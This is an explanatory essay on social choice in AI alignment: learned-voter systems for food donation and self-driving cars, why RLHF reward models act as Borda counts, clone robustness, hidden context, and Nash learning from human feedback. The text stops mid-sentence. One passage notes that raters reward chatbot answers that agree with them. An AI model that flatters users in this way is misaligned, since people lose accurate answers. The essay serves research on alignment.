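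Each participant answered 40 to 50 comparisons between imaginary recipients, described by factors such as travel time, the local poverty rate and the weeks since the last donation. Many then wrote a scoring rule by hand. Of the 15 who completed the study, ten chose to be represented by the model fitted to their answers and five by their own rule. On 50 new comparisons, the fitted models predicted between 56% and 94% of a participant's answers.

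For each donation, every model ranks all eligible recipients and a Borda count combines the rankings. All but one of the participants who discussed the weighting thought that a person's influence should depend on their role. On average they gave 46% of the votes to the staff, who know the whole operation, 24% to recipient organizations, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors. Only three staff members took part, so each had about 15 votes in 100, while each donor had fewer than two. The software shows the dispatcher the top twelve organizations and how each group ranked them, and the dispatcher makes the final choice.

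Lee and colleagues tested the system on 1,760 donations that dispatchers had placed over five months in 2018.

| | Dispatchers | Learned voters |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality between recipients (Gini index: 0 is equal, 100 is everything to one) | 68 | 42 |
| Share of donations going to the half that received least | about 5% | about 20% |
| Median poverty rate in the area served | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median household income in the area served | $42,255 | $40,275 |
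| Median distance driven | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

The learned voters did better on every measure, without the feared trade-off between fairness and distance. However, this was a simulation on past data, and real dispatchers might not follow the recommendations. The only other benchmark was a random choice among eligible recipients, which gave a Gini index of 32. The test therefore doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the vote and how much came from scoring every recipient consistently, and a formula written by one sensible employee might have done as well.

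It was also an easy case for aggregation, because people disagreed mainly about how much weight each factor should get. Every group's average model had distance among its top three factors and favoured organizations in greater need. Even so, one volunteer trusted the nonprofit less after she saw how little weight its staff gave to poverty and access to food.

Food Rescue Hero's *People over Algorithms* describes a food rescue platform that suggests recipients based on several factors, including the time since their last donation, but leaves the important decisions to the organizations that use it.

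### Whose views, and how to find them

Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that a vote among learned models does not remove the need for designers to make ethical decisions. Before any vote, somebody has to decide whose views count (standing), how to find out those views (measurement), and how to combine them (aggregation). Different decisions lead to different results, so society has no single view for a machine to discover. Designers cannot "let the AI figure it out", because the AI would first need instructions on whom to ask and how. Baum compares this to women's suffrage, which came about when men voted to give women the vote.

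The Moral Machine counted the preferences of anyone who visited a website, while the Pittsburgh food donation system left out the people who eat the food. Baum gives the example of a car that learns how fast to drive from its occupants, even though its pollution also affects everyone else, including future generations, who could vastly outnumber the people alive today.

People's preferences are difficult to measure because one person can hold several views. A committed environmentalist may drive fast, so a car's software would learn different preferences from her driving than from her answers to questions. At the Pittsburgh nonprofit, one staff member favoured poor areas when she wrote her scoring rule, but favoured short drives when she compared pairs of recipients, because she was then thinking about daily operations. After seeing the two models side by side, she chose the one based on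 her comparisons because she judged that travel time and the date of the last donation mattered most in practice.

People also answer the same question differently on different days. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) reports an experiment in which participants chose which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney, with some pairs repeated across several sessions. Whether a participant's answer stayed the same was related to how long they took and, more clearly, to how difficult they found the comparison. This complicates the use of learned voters, because designers most want guidance on difficult cases.

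*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) tracked such kidney choices over time and fitted models to them. For participants whose answers and fitted models were both unstable, the models' predictions got worse as time passed. The remedy depends on why the answers change. If people answer carelessly, more questions will help, and the errors may cancel across a large population, as Noothigattu and colleagues expect. If people have changed their minds, their old answers misrepresent them and the designer needs new ones. For example, a volunteer in Pittsburgh sometimes favoured large organizations and sometimes small ones, but concluded after writing out a rule that size should not matter.

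### What averaging does to a minority

Averaging everyone's weights looks even-handed, but Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, showed that it can give a minority less than its share. They imagined a population of two groups, each with uniform preferences, and drew each group's weights as an arrow of length one. If the differences between outcomes are equally likely to point in any direction, the angle between the arrows determines how often the groups disagree. At 90 degrees they disagree on half of all dilemmas, and at 180 degrees on all of them. The averaged arrow lies between the two, and the minority wins this share of the disputes:

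$$\frac{\text{angle between the average and the majority}}{\text{angle between the minority and the majority}}$$

If a 30% minority's arrow is at 90 degrees to the majority's, the average lies about 23 degrees from the majority's arrow, and the minority wins 26% of disputes. At 150 degrees, it wins only 13%. A minority arrow that points nearly the opposite way mostly shortens the majority's arrow and hardly turns it, so a minority loses influence as its disagreement grows. It still does better than it would under a separate majority vote on each dilemma, where it would lose every dispute.

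The result is worse if the groups can misreport. The majority can always exaggerate its difference from the minority just enough to move the average to its own true position. In the 90-degree example, it needs to tilt its arrow by about 25 degrees. Feffer and colleagues proved that the majority wins every dispute whenever the groups reach an equilibrium, meaning a pair of reports where neither group could gain by changing its own. There is no equilibrium if the groups are close in size and almost diametrically opposed.

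This kind of manipulation requires people to know roughly where the average lies and how large the groups are, which visitors to the Moral Machine had little way of knowing. Lee and colleagues also think that their participants could not benefit from misreporting, because each model votes on many unpredictable donations. This argument is less convincing for recipient organizations, since a small food pantry could favour small organizations in every comparison and expect to gain over time.

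Other rules avoid the incentive to exaggerate but also have drawbacks. If a designer takes the median of each weight instead of the average, the majority wins every dispute in the two-group model, even when everyone is honest. Drawing one person's preferences at random lets a 30% minority win 30% of the disputes on average, but a lottery is easier to accept for 100 food donations a day than for a fatal crash.

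### Should a vote settle ethical questions at all?

Baum concludes that designers should worry less about whether to aggregate people's views and more about decisions such as who counts. He accepts that people should have a say in what affects them, and that a vote can reduce how much designers impose their own views. His critique weakens the case for aggregation, but he points out that designers who choose an ethical theory themselves face similar decisions. A utilitarian, for example, has to decide whether future generations' welfare counts.

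In the workshop paper *Position*, Kazeev and Phan (2026) go further and reject aggregated preferences as a target for AI. They argue that people's judgments in the moment often work against what they want on reflection. For instance, people say they want accurate and honest AI, but they reward answers that agree with them. Kazeev and Phan propose that developers train AI for competence, within limits of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, regardless of what raters prefer. Different values could still shape an AI's behaviour where they are compatible with these requirements.

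Their argument is strongest for questions with checkable answers and does much less to settle the cases here. Dispatchers can know every distance and poverty rate and still disagree about how many extra miles a needier neighbourhood is worth. Kazeev and Phan themselves treat the choice between contested goals as a legitimate trade-off between values, so someone still has to combine people's views on it.

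It is also sometimes unclear which of their views people aspire to. The staff member in Pittsburgh described her scoring rule as the more idealistic of her two models, but on reflection she chose the other one. Baum adds that careful reflection does not reliably improve people's ethics. He cites the philosopher David Benatar, whose reasoning led him to conclude that having children is wrong.

The designers of both systems kept some matters out of the vote. Noothigattu and colleagues apply legal constraints first and suggest adding ethical principles over time, with the vote deciding whatever remains. They also question whether a car should consider gender or profession, although their model has weights for both. Lee and colleagues left out the recipients' addresses and types of organization because these could hint at the race, gender or age of the people served and bias the answers.

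A vote also limits people to the options the designers offer. *What if I Don’t Like any of the Choices?*, a paper on algorithms for assigning students, argues that collecting individual preferences can hinder distributive justice and that people need more expressive ways to take part. Visitors to the Moral Machine could choose who should die when a car's brakes failed, but they could not ask for slower cars. Feffer and colleagues also want people to be able to debate and reconcile their values, because they doubt that a better voting mechanism alone can do this.

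## Chatbots trained on pooled human ratings

The builders of the car and food-donation systems fitted a model to each person's answers and then combined the models. Chatbot developers usually pool all their raters' comparisons and fit one reward model to them, without giving the program the raters' identities. This makes sense if every answer has a true quality that raters perceive with some error. If raters want different things, fitting the model amounts to a vote, and mathematicians worked out long ago which voting rule it follows.

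### Why fitting a reward model is a Borda count

Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each answer $x$ a score $r(x)$ and assumes that a rater picks $x$ over $y$ with probability

$$\sigma(r(x)-r(y)),\qquad \text{where } \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

Two answers with equal scores each win half the time. An answer that leads by 1 point wins 73% of the time, and one that leads by 3 points wins 95%. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible, by minimizing a loss equal to the sum of $-\log\sigma(r(\text{chosen})-r(\text{rejected}))$ over all the comparisons.

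Halpern and colleagues give a short proof of what this does when raters disagree. Take several answers to one question. Suppose that raters have compared every pair equally often and without limit, and that the program may give each answer any score it likes. Let $p(x,y)$ be the share of raters who prefer $x$ to $y$. The loss is then proportional to

$$L(r)=-\sum_{x\neq y}p(x,y)\,\log\sigma(r(x)-r(y)).$$

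At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each score is zero. Because $p(x,y)+p(y,x)=1$, this condition simplifies to

$$\sum_{y\neq x}p(x,y)=\sum_{y\neq x}\sigma(r(x)-r(y))\quad\text{for every answer }x.$$

The left side is $x$'s Borda count divided by the number of raters. Adding ½ to both sides gives the right side its missing term for $x$ against itself, since $\sigma(0)$ is ½. The right side is then $f(r(x))$, where $f(t)=\sum_y\sigma(t-r(y))$. Because $f$ is the same for every answer and increases with $t$, one answer has a higher score than another exactly when it has a higher Borda count.

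Ernst Zermelo published the equation in 1929 in a paper on rating tournament players. Bradley and Terry rediscovered it, as did Lester Ford in 1957, and in 2009 Anderson and colleagues stated the link to Borda in nearly its present form. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) applied it to RLHF in *Distributional Preference Learning*. They also showed that the ranking stays the same if the developer adds a small penalty on large scores, which guarantees that a best set of scores exists.

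Suppose five raters judge three answers, and three of them rank A>B>C while two rank B>C>A. A beats B by 3 to 2 and C by 3 to 2, so A is the Condorcet winner. But the Borda counts are 6 for A, 7 for B and 2 for C, so the reward model ranks B first. If we set C's score to 0, the fitted scores are about 1.24 for A and 1.55 for B. These scores imply that 42% of raters would choose A over B, but 60% do. No three scores can reproduce all three head-to-head results, so the best fit matches each answer's average win rate.

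If C is removed, only the 3-to-2 vote between A and B is left, and A gets the higher score. The choice between A and B therefore depends on whether the dataset happens to include C, an answer that all five raters rank below B.

B is a defensible winner, since nobody ranks it last, while two of the five raters rank A last. Borda favours broadly acceptable answers, which many people would want from a chatbot that serves everybody. Critics object that the rule favours bland options over distinctive ones that some people love and others dislike.

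A small lead in the scores can become a large one in the chatbot's behaviour. When developers adjust the language model towards high scores, they also penalize it for moving far from its earlier behaviour. In the ideal case, this multiplies the probability of each answer $x$ by $e^{\beta r(x)}$, where $r(x)$ is the answer's score and $\beta$ is the strength of the adjustment, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. Suppose a chatbot used to give A and B equally often, and B scores slightly higher although most raters prefer A. After the adjustment, the chatbot gives B about 1.4 times as often as A with $\beta=1$, and about 21 times as often with $\beta=10$.

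### Near-copies

In the example with five raters, every rater ranks B and C next to each other, so voting theorists would call C a clone of B. B might be a recipe, and C the same recipe with one clumsy sentence. Nicolaus Tideman introduced the axiom that near-copies should not affect who wins in 1987. Plurality violates it, as in the example of the two-floor restaurant, and so does the Borda count. The number of wordings of one answer in the data depends on how the developer sampled the answers, not on what people want.

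Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, adapted Tideman's requirement to reward models. They represent each answer as a point in space, so that similar answers lie close together. A training method is robust to approximate clones if, for any tolerance $\delta>0$, there is a distance $\varepsilon>0$ such that adding a new answer within $\varepsilon$ of an existing one has two effects:

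- The new answer and the one it resembles get scores within $\delta$ of each other.
- No existing answer's score changes by more than $\delta$.

They proved that standard Bradley–Terry training does not meet this condition. Suppose that of ten raters, seven rank A>B>C and three rank B>C>A. A wins 70% of its comparisons and B wins 65%, so A ranks first. Now add a paraphrase of C that every rater places next to C, with the raters evenly split on which of the two is better. A still wins 70%, but B now wins 77% and ranks first, because every rater prefers it to both C and the paraphrase.

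Procaccia and colleagues repair this by giving each answer a weight for how unusual it is and multiplying each comparison's term in the loss by the weights of both answers. An answer's weight is the share of the space that lies closer to it than to any other answer in the data. If the space is a unit square and the answers sit at three of its corners, (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1), the weights are 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near-copy of the last answer at (0.9, 1) lowers the first two weights only slightly, to 0.34 and 0.24. The original's weight falls to 0.025 and the copy's is 0.395, so together they count for about as much as the original did alone. In the case with ten raters, C and its paraphrase would likewise share one answer's weight, and A would return to first place.

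The repair assumes that raters are almost evenly split between answers that are almost the same. This assumption fails in the example with five raters if B and C are near-copies, because all five reliably prefer B to C. B therefore still comes first, ahead of A, after the reweighting.

Procaccia and colleagues tested their method on the request "Describe Paris". OpenAI's GPT-4o mini wrote the descriptions and simulated three types of raters, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. With the original data, standard training gave descriptions about romance the highest average score. After the researchers added near-copies, art came first. The weighted version gave roughly the same scores with and without the near-copies. The researchers chose the near-copies themselves, and they do not claim to know how common the problem is in real data. Their method also requires the developer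 to decide how to measure the distance between two answers. Halpern and colleagues point out that this replaces the task of finding duplicates with that of specifying when two answers count as close.

### Criteria that the reward model cannot see

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but is not part of the reward model's input. Examples include the rater's identity, the day of the week, a lapse of attention, and the instructions the rater was following. The Borda result covers all of these because the proof uses only the share of comparisons that each answer wins, regardless of why it wins them.

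One example is a chatbot that advises students applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which the US government gives to students from low-income families. If the chatbot is trained on users' ratings, it learns to leave the grants out. If 80% of users lose 1 point of benefit from reading about the grants and the other 20% gain 10, mentioning them gives an average benefit of 1.2 points, but 80% of users still prefer the answer that leaves them out. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) lists this down-weighting of minorities among the known problems of RLHF.

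The scores do rank answers by average benefit if raters' departures from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every answer, except with some unusual distributions. The same kind of assumption made the voting rules agree in the averaged model for self-driving cars. That assumption fails for the grants, where a few people care far more than the rest. However, Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that giving extreme preferences their full weight could be dangerous.

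They also tested a case where the hidden context was the raters' instructions. In a dataset from Anthropic, raters judged some pairs of answers by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. The researchers trained reward models on each part and on both together. They then showed the models pairs of replies, one safe and one harmful, to jailbreaks, which are requests written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help.

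| Training data and method | Scored the harmful reply higher | Agreed with raters on which answer was more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness comparisons | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness comparisons | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, one score per answer | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, low end of a range of scores | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The model trained on both parts often preferred the harmful reply, since its helpfulness could outweigh its harm in a pooled score. For the last row, the researchers trained a model to predict a range of scores for each answer, reflecting how much judgments of it vary. They then ranked answers by the bottom 1% of the range. The improvement came from using the low end, because the average of the same range did worse than a single score, at 32.1%. Ranking by the low end is a different aggregation rule, which comes close to giving a veto to any group that strongly objects to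 an answer. Such a veto is attractive when users ask for bomb recipes, but less so when they ask political questions.

The range also helps developers detect hidden context. In one version of the method, the answers themselves accounted for 89% of the variation in scores for helpfulness data and 77% for harmlessness data, but only 53% when the researchers mixed the two. A developer could notice such a drop without knowing which instructions each rater had followed.

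Some developers have several raters judge each pair of answers and keep only the majority's verdict, treating the dissent as noise. This changes the voting rule from Borda to Copeland. As Halpern and colleagues explain, a reward model trained on majority verdicts ranks answers by how many head-to-head votes they win. In the example with five raters, A wins two such votes, B one and C none, so A now comes first. Under this rule, a 3-to-2 majority counts for as much as a unanimous one. If a developer collects only one judgment per pair, there is no majority to take, and the rule is still Borda.

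### How a reward model can overrule everyone

If a reward model can give each answer any score, training never reverses a unanimous preference. When everybody prefers $x$ to $y$, anyone who prefers $y$ to some third answer also prefers $x$ to that third answer, so $x$ has the higher Borda count. But a chatbot will produce answers that nobody has rated, so in practice a reward model has to calculate scores from an answer's features, using the same formula for every answer.

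Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, proved that a linear reward model trained on pooled ratings can score one answer above another even when every rater prefers the other. A linear reward model multiplies each feature of an answer by a weight and adds up the results. A developer gets one by freezing a finished language model and training only a last layer on top. The proof uses six answers, but Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, point out that four are enough. In an example with four answers, two features and three raters, raters 1 and 2 each give the first feature a weight of 1 and the second a weight of 2, and rater 3 gives them weights of −1 and 0.

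| Answer | Features | Value to raters 1 and 2 | Value to rater 3 | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | (2, 1) | 4 | −2 | 0.87 |
| X | (1, 1) | 3 | −1 | 0.54 |
| Y | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Z | (−0.01, 0.01) | 0.01 | 0.01 | −0.001 |

All three raters prefer Z to Y. But when we fit one linear Bradley–Terry model to all their comparisons, the weights are about 0.33 and 0.21, and Z scores below Y. The raters disagree about how W and X compare with each other and with the other two answers. These comparisons involve large differences in the features, so they account for most of the loss and largely determine the weights. Z scores above Y only if the second weight is larger than the first, which would slightly improve the prediction for Y and Z but worsen the other predictions by more. If each answer had its own score, the program could raise Z's without changing the others.

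The general proof follows the same plan. Ge and colleagues start with two answers at the same point and find the best weights. They then move one answer slightly, in a direction that every rater likes but lowers its score under those weights. If the move is small enough, refitting the model barely changes the weights, so the answer every rater prefers still scores lower. The proof covers Bradley–Terry and a broad family of other convex losses. It assumes that the program has every rater's full ranking, so more data would not fix the problem. In *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026) noted that the published proof contains one wrong parameter value. Changing it makes the argument work.

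Training on majority verdicts does not solve the problem. Ge and colleagues proved that any linear rule that uses only the winner of each majority vote will sometimes contradict a unanimous preference. They also showed that such training satisfies a different axiom, which they call pairwise majority consistency. It requires the output to match the ranking formed by the head-to-head majorities whenever such a ranking exists and some linear model can produce it.

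Their own rule satisfies both axioms. It fills the ranking from the top, giving each place to the answer with the highest Copeland score among those that some linear model could put there without reversing a unanimous preference. The rule needs at least one linear model that respects every unanimous preference, which the researchers guarantee by assuming that each rater's own ranking fits some linear model. Kemeny's rule normally respects unanimous preferences, but it can violate them when it is limited to rankings that a linear model can produce.

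Hollender and Kraiczy showed that the failure also occurs in models more complex than linear ones. It persists when the score is a polynomial of any fixed degree. It also persists for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two, under suitable limits on the size of their parameters. The counterexamples become more elaborate as the model grows. For polynomials of degree 10, the construction uses 112 carefully placed answers. They conjecture, but have not proved, that deeper networks and transformers, the kind of network behind today's chatbots, have the same problem.

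In their explanation, disagreement limits how large the model's weights can be, because a large weight would be heavily penalized in the comparisons of whichever side loses. Comparisons that are frequent or involve large differences then have the most influence over how the model uses its small weights. This suggests changing the data and keeping the training method. Hollender and Kraiczy proved that a linear model respects every unanimous preference if the differences between compared answers point in all directions equally often and all have the same length. Covering all directions is not enough if the lengths vary.

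Even with such ideal data, training can still violate majority consistency, though Hollender and Kraiczy question whether that axiom is desirable here. If 51% of raters have one set of weights and 49% have another, majority consistency requires the model to adopt the first set entirely. A shift of two percentage points would switch the model entirely to the second set, and many people would prefer a compromise.

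Nasipuri and colleagues measured how often linear models break these axioms on real preferences. They used data from an experiment in which groups of five people each ranked four AI-written statements, and sampled 500 groups at a time. A linear Bradley–Terry model reversed 2.24% of the unanimous preferences and 22.71% of the other majority preferences. Their own method, which directly penalizes such reversals, cut these rates to 0.44% and 1.72%. The test counted reversals among the comparisons used to train the models, so the results are weak evidence about new statements. But they suggest that models reverse narrow majorities much more often than unanimous preferences.

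Hundreds of raters will rarely all prefer the same answer. Hollender and Kraiczy think the result matters more when the "voters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and each comparison records which answer follows one of them better. One answer can easily be better on all three, and a reward model could still give the higher score to the other, which is less helpful, less honest and more harmful.

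### Does Arrow's theorem rule out alignment with many people?

In *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, Mishra (2023) uses social choice theory to argue that no unique voting protocol can align AI systems with everyone through RLHF and a democratic process. He also argues that an AI aligned with the values of all individuals will always violate some of an individual user's private ethical preferences, so universal alignment by RLHF is impossible.

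The first claim builds on Arrow's theorem, which does apply. A reward model with free scores turns raters' rankings into a single ranking, so it must fail one of Arrow's conditions. Like any Borda count, it fails the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which is why C could affect the order of A and B. A developer therefore has to choose which condition to weaken. One weaker condition, robustness to clones, requires only that near-copies of an answer make no difference. Procaccia and colleagues showed that a reward model can meet it if raters' judgments change gradually from one answer to the next.

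Conitzer and colleagues note that a similar impossibility theorem holds for rules that pick a single winner, so it doesn't help much to reply that a chatbot needs only one answer, not a full ranking. Two other replies help more.

A chatbot can vary its answers because language models draw each reply from a probability distribution. A developer can therefore aim for a maximal lottery over the possible answers. If majority preferences form a cycle, the lottery spreads its probability over several answers, so nobody has to break the cycle arbitrarily. Adding exact copies of an answer doesn't change the other answers' probabilities, although adding approximate copies can. The drawback is that two people who ask the same question may get conflicting replies, which is tolerable for advice on naming a cat but much less so for a question about abortion law.

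The other reply is to use strength of preference, which Arrow excluded, but the usual form of RLHF data makes this difficult. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method that uses only pooled comparisons can always rank answers by their average benefit, so some welfare is inevitably lost. Procaccia and colleagues proved a similar result that holds even with two raters and two answers. Suppose raters are evenly split between two answers. They might all be indifferent, or each half might strongly prefer the answer it chose, and one comparison per rater cannot show which.

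Collecting slightly more information from each rater can help. Halpern and colleagues describe work showing that, under certain assumptions about the structure of preferences, two comparisons per rater are enough to identify the types of rater and how common each type is. Asking raters to pick the best of three answers can also work, and the time a rater takes to decide partly indicates how much they care. A developer who knows the types can choose an answer by its average benefit, or by a rule that gives more weight to those it would leave worst off. But any such rule assumes that one person's benefit can be compared with another's.

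Mishra's claim about private preferences resembles a theorem that the economist Amartya Sen proved in 1970. For example, suppose a chatbot can tell crude jokes to Ann, to Bob or to neither. Ann would most like it to tell none, but would rather hear them herself than let Bob enjoy them. Bob would most like Ann to hear them, and would rather hear them himself than have none told. If each decides what they hear, Ann's choice puts "neither" above "Ann", and Bob's puts "Bob" above "neither". But both prefer "Ann" to "Bob", so the preferences form a cycle. A developer can avoid this by giving each user control of their own settings and ignoring what other users think of them. This overrides a preference that Ann and Bob share, but that seems a minor loss when the preference is about each other's private business.

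Mishra recommends that developers build AI for specific groups of users. This reduces disagreement but does not remove it, because members of a group also differ. Halpern and colleagues add that an AI tailored to one person may narrow what that person reads and reinforce the views they already hold.

He also proposes that governments require developers to disclose their voting rules. This is sensible even if universal alignment is less hopeless than he suggests, because the theorems leave several defensible rules and no neutral way to choose among them. However, the rule's name would not be enough. In the example with five raters, an outsider could not tell whether A or B would win without knowing which answers the raters compared and whether the developer had reduced their judgments to majority verdicts.

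## Training on majority comparisons without a single score

A reward model has to place every answer on one scale, so its scores often cannot reproduce the head-to-head results between answers. Some researchers therefore train chatbots directly on those results.

### A game between two models

In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) replaced the reward model with a preference model, which takes a request and two answers and estimates the probability that a randomly chosen rater prefers the first. Developers can start by prompting a language model to choose the better answer, then train it further on human comparisons. In the example with five raters, given enough data, the preference model's estimate for A against B would be 60% whether or not the dataset contained C, whereas a reward model's order of A and B depends on C.

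The preference model then acts as the referee in a game between two chatbots. Both answer the same request, and each tries to give the answer that raters prefer. If $\pi$ and $\pi'$ are the two chatbots' probability distributions over answers, and $P(\pi\succ\pi')$ is the chance that a rater prefers an answer from $\pi$ to one from $\pi'$, the aim of training is to find

$$\pi^*=\arg\max_{\pi}\min_{\pi'}P(\pi\succ\pi').$$

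This is the chatbot that does best against its toughest rival. No chatbot can guarantee more than ½, because a rival could copy it. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 implies that some chatbot guarantees exactly ½, so on average, raters don't prefer any rival's answers to its own. The method is named after the Nash equilibrium because two copies of this chatbot are in one, since neither could do better by changing its answers.

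### Solving a cycle by hand

For a single request and a short list of answers, the solution is a maximal lottery. We can find it from the majority-margin matrix, which lists for each pair the share of raters who prefer the first answer minus the share who prefer the second:

$$M(x,y)=P(x\succ y)-P(y\succ x).$$

Suppose that of eleven raters, five rank A>B>C, four rank B>C>A and two rank C>A>B. A beats B by 7 to 4, B beats C by 9 to 2, and C beats A by 6 to 5. In elevenths, the margins are:

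| | against A | against B | against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 3 | −1 |
| B | −3 | 0 | 7 |
| C | 1 | −7 | 0 |

A lottery that gives the three answers probabilities $a$, $b$ and $c$ is maximal if its expected margin is at least zero against every rival lottery. We only need to check rivals that always give the same answer, because any other rival's margin is an average of theirs. The conditions are:

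- against A: $-3b+c\ge 0$
- against B: $3a-7c\ge 0$
- against C: $-a+7b\ge 0$

Together they give $7b\ge a\ge \tfrac{7}{3}c\ge 7b$, so all of these must be equal. Then $a=7b$ and $c=3b$, and because probabilities sum to one, the lottery gives A 7/11, B 1/11 and C 3/11. In any three-way cycle, each answer's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two.

The reward model would rank these answers by Borda count, which gives B 13 points, A 12 and C 8. Strong training towards high scores would therefore make the chatbot almost always answer B, even though B is the least likely answer under the lottery.

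If there is a Condorcet winner, the maximal lottery gives it all the probability. Suppose A beats every other answer, but a lottery sometimes picks another answer. Always answering A ties with that lottery when it picks A and beats it otherwise, so the lottery is not maximal. In the example with five raters, Nash learning therefore always answers A, while the reward model ranks B first.

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) uses the same five ballots, with colours as the options, to argue that RLHF fails to respect majorities. It proves that Nash learning approximates maximal lotteries. It also cites a theorem that maximal lotteries are the only randomized voting rule that satisfies probabilistic versions of the main conditions of Arrow's theorem.

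Munos and colleagues think the method also reflects the diversity of raters better. They imagine three groups of nearly equal size whose preferences form a cycle. A reward model favours one answer, and a tiny change in group sizes can make it switch entirely to another. The Nash solution gives each answer about a third of the probability and changes gradually, but only because of the cycle. If raters choose between two answers and support for one rises from 49% to 51%, the maximal lottery moves from never giving that answer to always giving it.

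### Learning by self-play

A chatbot can produce far too many answers for anyone to fill in the matrix, so developers approach the equilibrium by training the chatbot against a rival over many requests. Both answer each request, and the preference model estimates the chance that a rater would prefer the chatbot's answer. The training program then makes that answer more likely in future if the chance is above ½ and less likely if it is below.

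The simplest rival to train the chatbot against is its current version. But when majority preferences form a cycle, a chatbot that mostly answers A can learn to answer C, then B, then A again. The average of all its past versions approaches the equilibrium, but storing many versions of a large model takes a lot of memory. Munos and colleagues instead use a rival that blends the current model with the starting model. They proved that the latest version then approaches the equilibrium, with an error that shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of steps.

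Their proof assumes that the program can adjust each answer's probability separately, but in a real language model each adjustment affects many answers. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) analyses self-play under a more realistic assumption. It proves that simple self-play converges, but also identifies a possible instability. It then introduces a stabilized version and applies it to training language models.

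As in RLHF, a penalty keeps the chatbot near its starting point, because the preference model is less reliable on unfamiliar answers. Each player loses $\tau$ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much its distribution differs from the starting model's. The game then has exactly one equilibrium, and the answer the majority prefers no longer gets all the probability. Suppose 60% of raters prefer A to B and the starting model gives each equally often. The odds of A at the equilibrium are $e^{(0.6-0.5)/\tau}$ to 1, so the chatbot gives A 73% of the time if $\tau$ is 0.1, and practically always if $\tau$ is 0.01.

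The penalty preserves the habits of the starting model, whatever they are, so it does not necessarily protect minorities. Maura-Rivero and colleagues make this objection to the penalty in RLHF, pointing out that a model trained only to predict text is not guaranteed to reflect anyone's values.

Munos and colleagues tried several versions on a language model that summarizes texts. They used another model, Google's PaLM 2 Large, to judge pairs of summaries.

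| Rival during training | How often the judge preferred the result to the RLHF model's summary |
|---|---|
| The current model (pure self-play) | 48.9% |
| Mostly the current model, blended with the starting model | 59.8% |
| Mostly the starting model, blended with the current model | 28.4% |
| The starting model only | 14.8% |

The 59.8% was the best result from six blends, and Munos and colleagues say they did not intend the experiment to show that one method is superior. The preference model and the reward model may also have differed in quality. A single AI judge applies one set of preferences, so the test doesn't show whether Nash learning serves people who disagree. Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested that more directly in controlled experiments with conflicting preferences, and found that their method followed majorities and handled cycles and irrelevant alternatives better than standard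 RLHF.

### What comparisons cannot reveal about average benefit

Following majorities can fail to do the most good on average, because votes don't show how much people care. If one rater values answer X at 1 and Y at 0, while another values X at 0.4 and Y at 0.5, each answer gets one vote but X is better on average. If the strengths of their preferences were swapped, so that the first rater slightly preferred X and the second strongly preferred Y, the votes would be the same but Y would be better on average.

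Raters' inconsistency provides some extra information about how strongly they prefer one answer to another, because people pick the answer they like less more often when they barely care which is chosen. Suppose a rater who values X at $u(X)$ and Y at $u(Y)$ picks X with probability $\sigma(\eta(u(X)-u(Y)))$, where $\eta$ is the sharpness of their comparisons. This is the Bradley–Terry model with separate values for each rater, on a scale from 0 to 1. At $\eta=5$, a rater picks the answer they value more 82% of the time if the gap in value is 0.3, and 99.3% of the time if the gap is 1.

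This probability levels off as the gap grows, so strong preferences count for too little in the pooled share of votes. If it rose in a straight line, the average gap could be calculated exactly from that share. Suppose one rater prefers X by 1 and two others prefer Y by 0.3 each, again with $\eta=5$. On average X is better by 0.13, but it wins only 45% of comparisons. X would also win 45% if all three raters preferred Y by about 0.04.

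### The price in the worst case

Since no method can always find the best answer, researchers ask how much it can lose. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, answered this for several training methods. Let $W(\pi)$ be the average benefit that a population gets from a chatbot $\pi$. The distortion of a training method is

$$\sup_{\text{populations}}\ \frac{\max_{\pi'}W(\pi')}{W(\pi)},$$

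where $\pi$ is the chatbot that the method produces from unlimited comparisons. A distortion of 2 means that users might get half the average benefit they could have had.

In the older theory, where voters never make mistakes, the Borda count has infinite distortion, and even rules that use chance get worse as the number of options grows. With noisy raters, Gölz and colleagues found limits on distortion that depend only on $\eta$, not on the number of answers.

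They first proved that some loss is unavoidable if each rater makes one comparison. Take $\eta=5$ and a long list of answers. About 2.5% of raters value a special answer at 1 and everything else at 0. The rest value the special answer at 0 and all the others at 0.01. The small group almost always votes for the special answer, while the large group votes against it only slightly more than half the time, because it hardly cares. The two effects cancel and every comparison splits evenly. No rule can tell which answer is special, although its average benefit is about 2.5 times that of any other. In general, the loss in this example approaches a factor of

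$$\frac{\eta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\eta}}{1-e^{-\eta}},$$

which is close to $\eta/2$ when $\eta$ is large.

Nash learning never does worse than this. The proof traps the curve $\sigma$ between straight lines. For any two answers, the share of raters who prefer $x$ to $y$ satisfies

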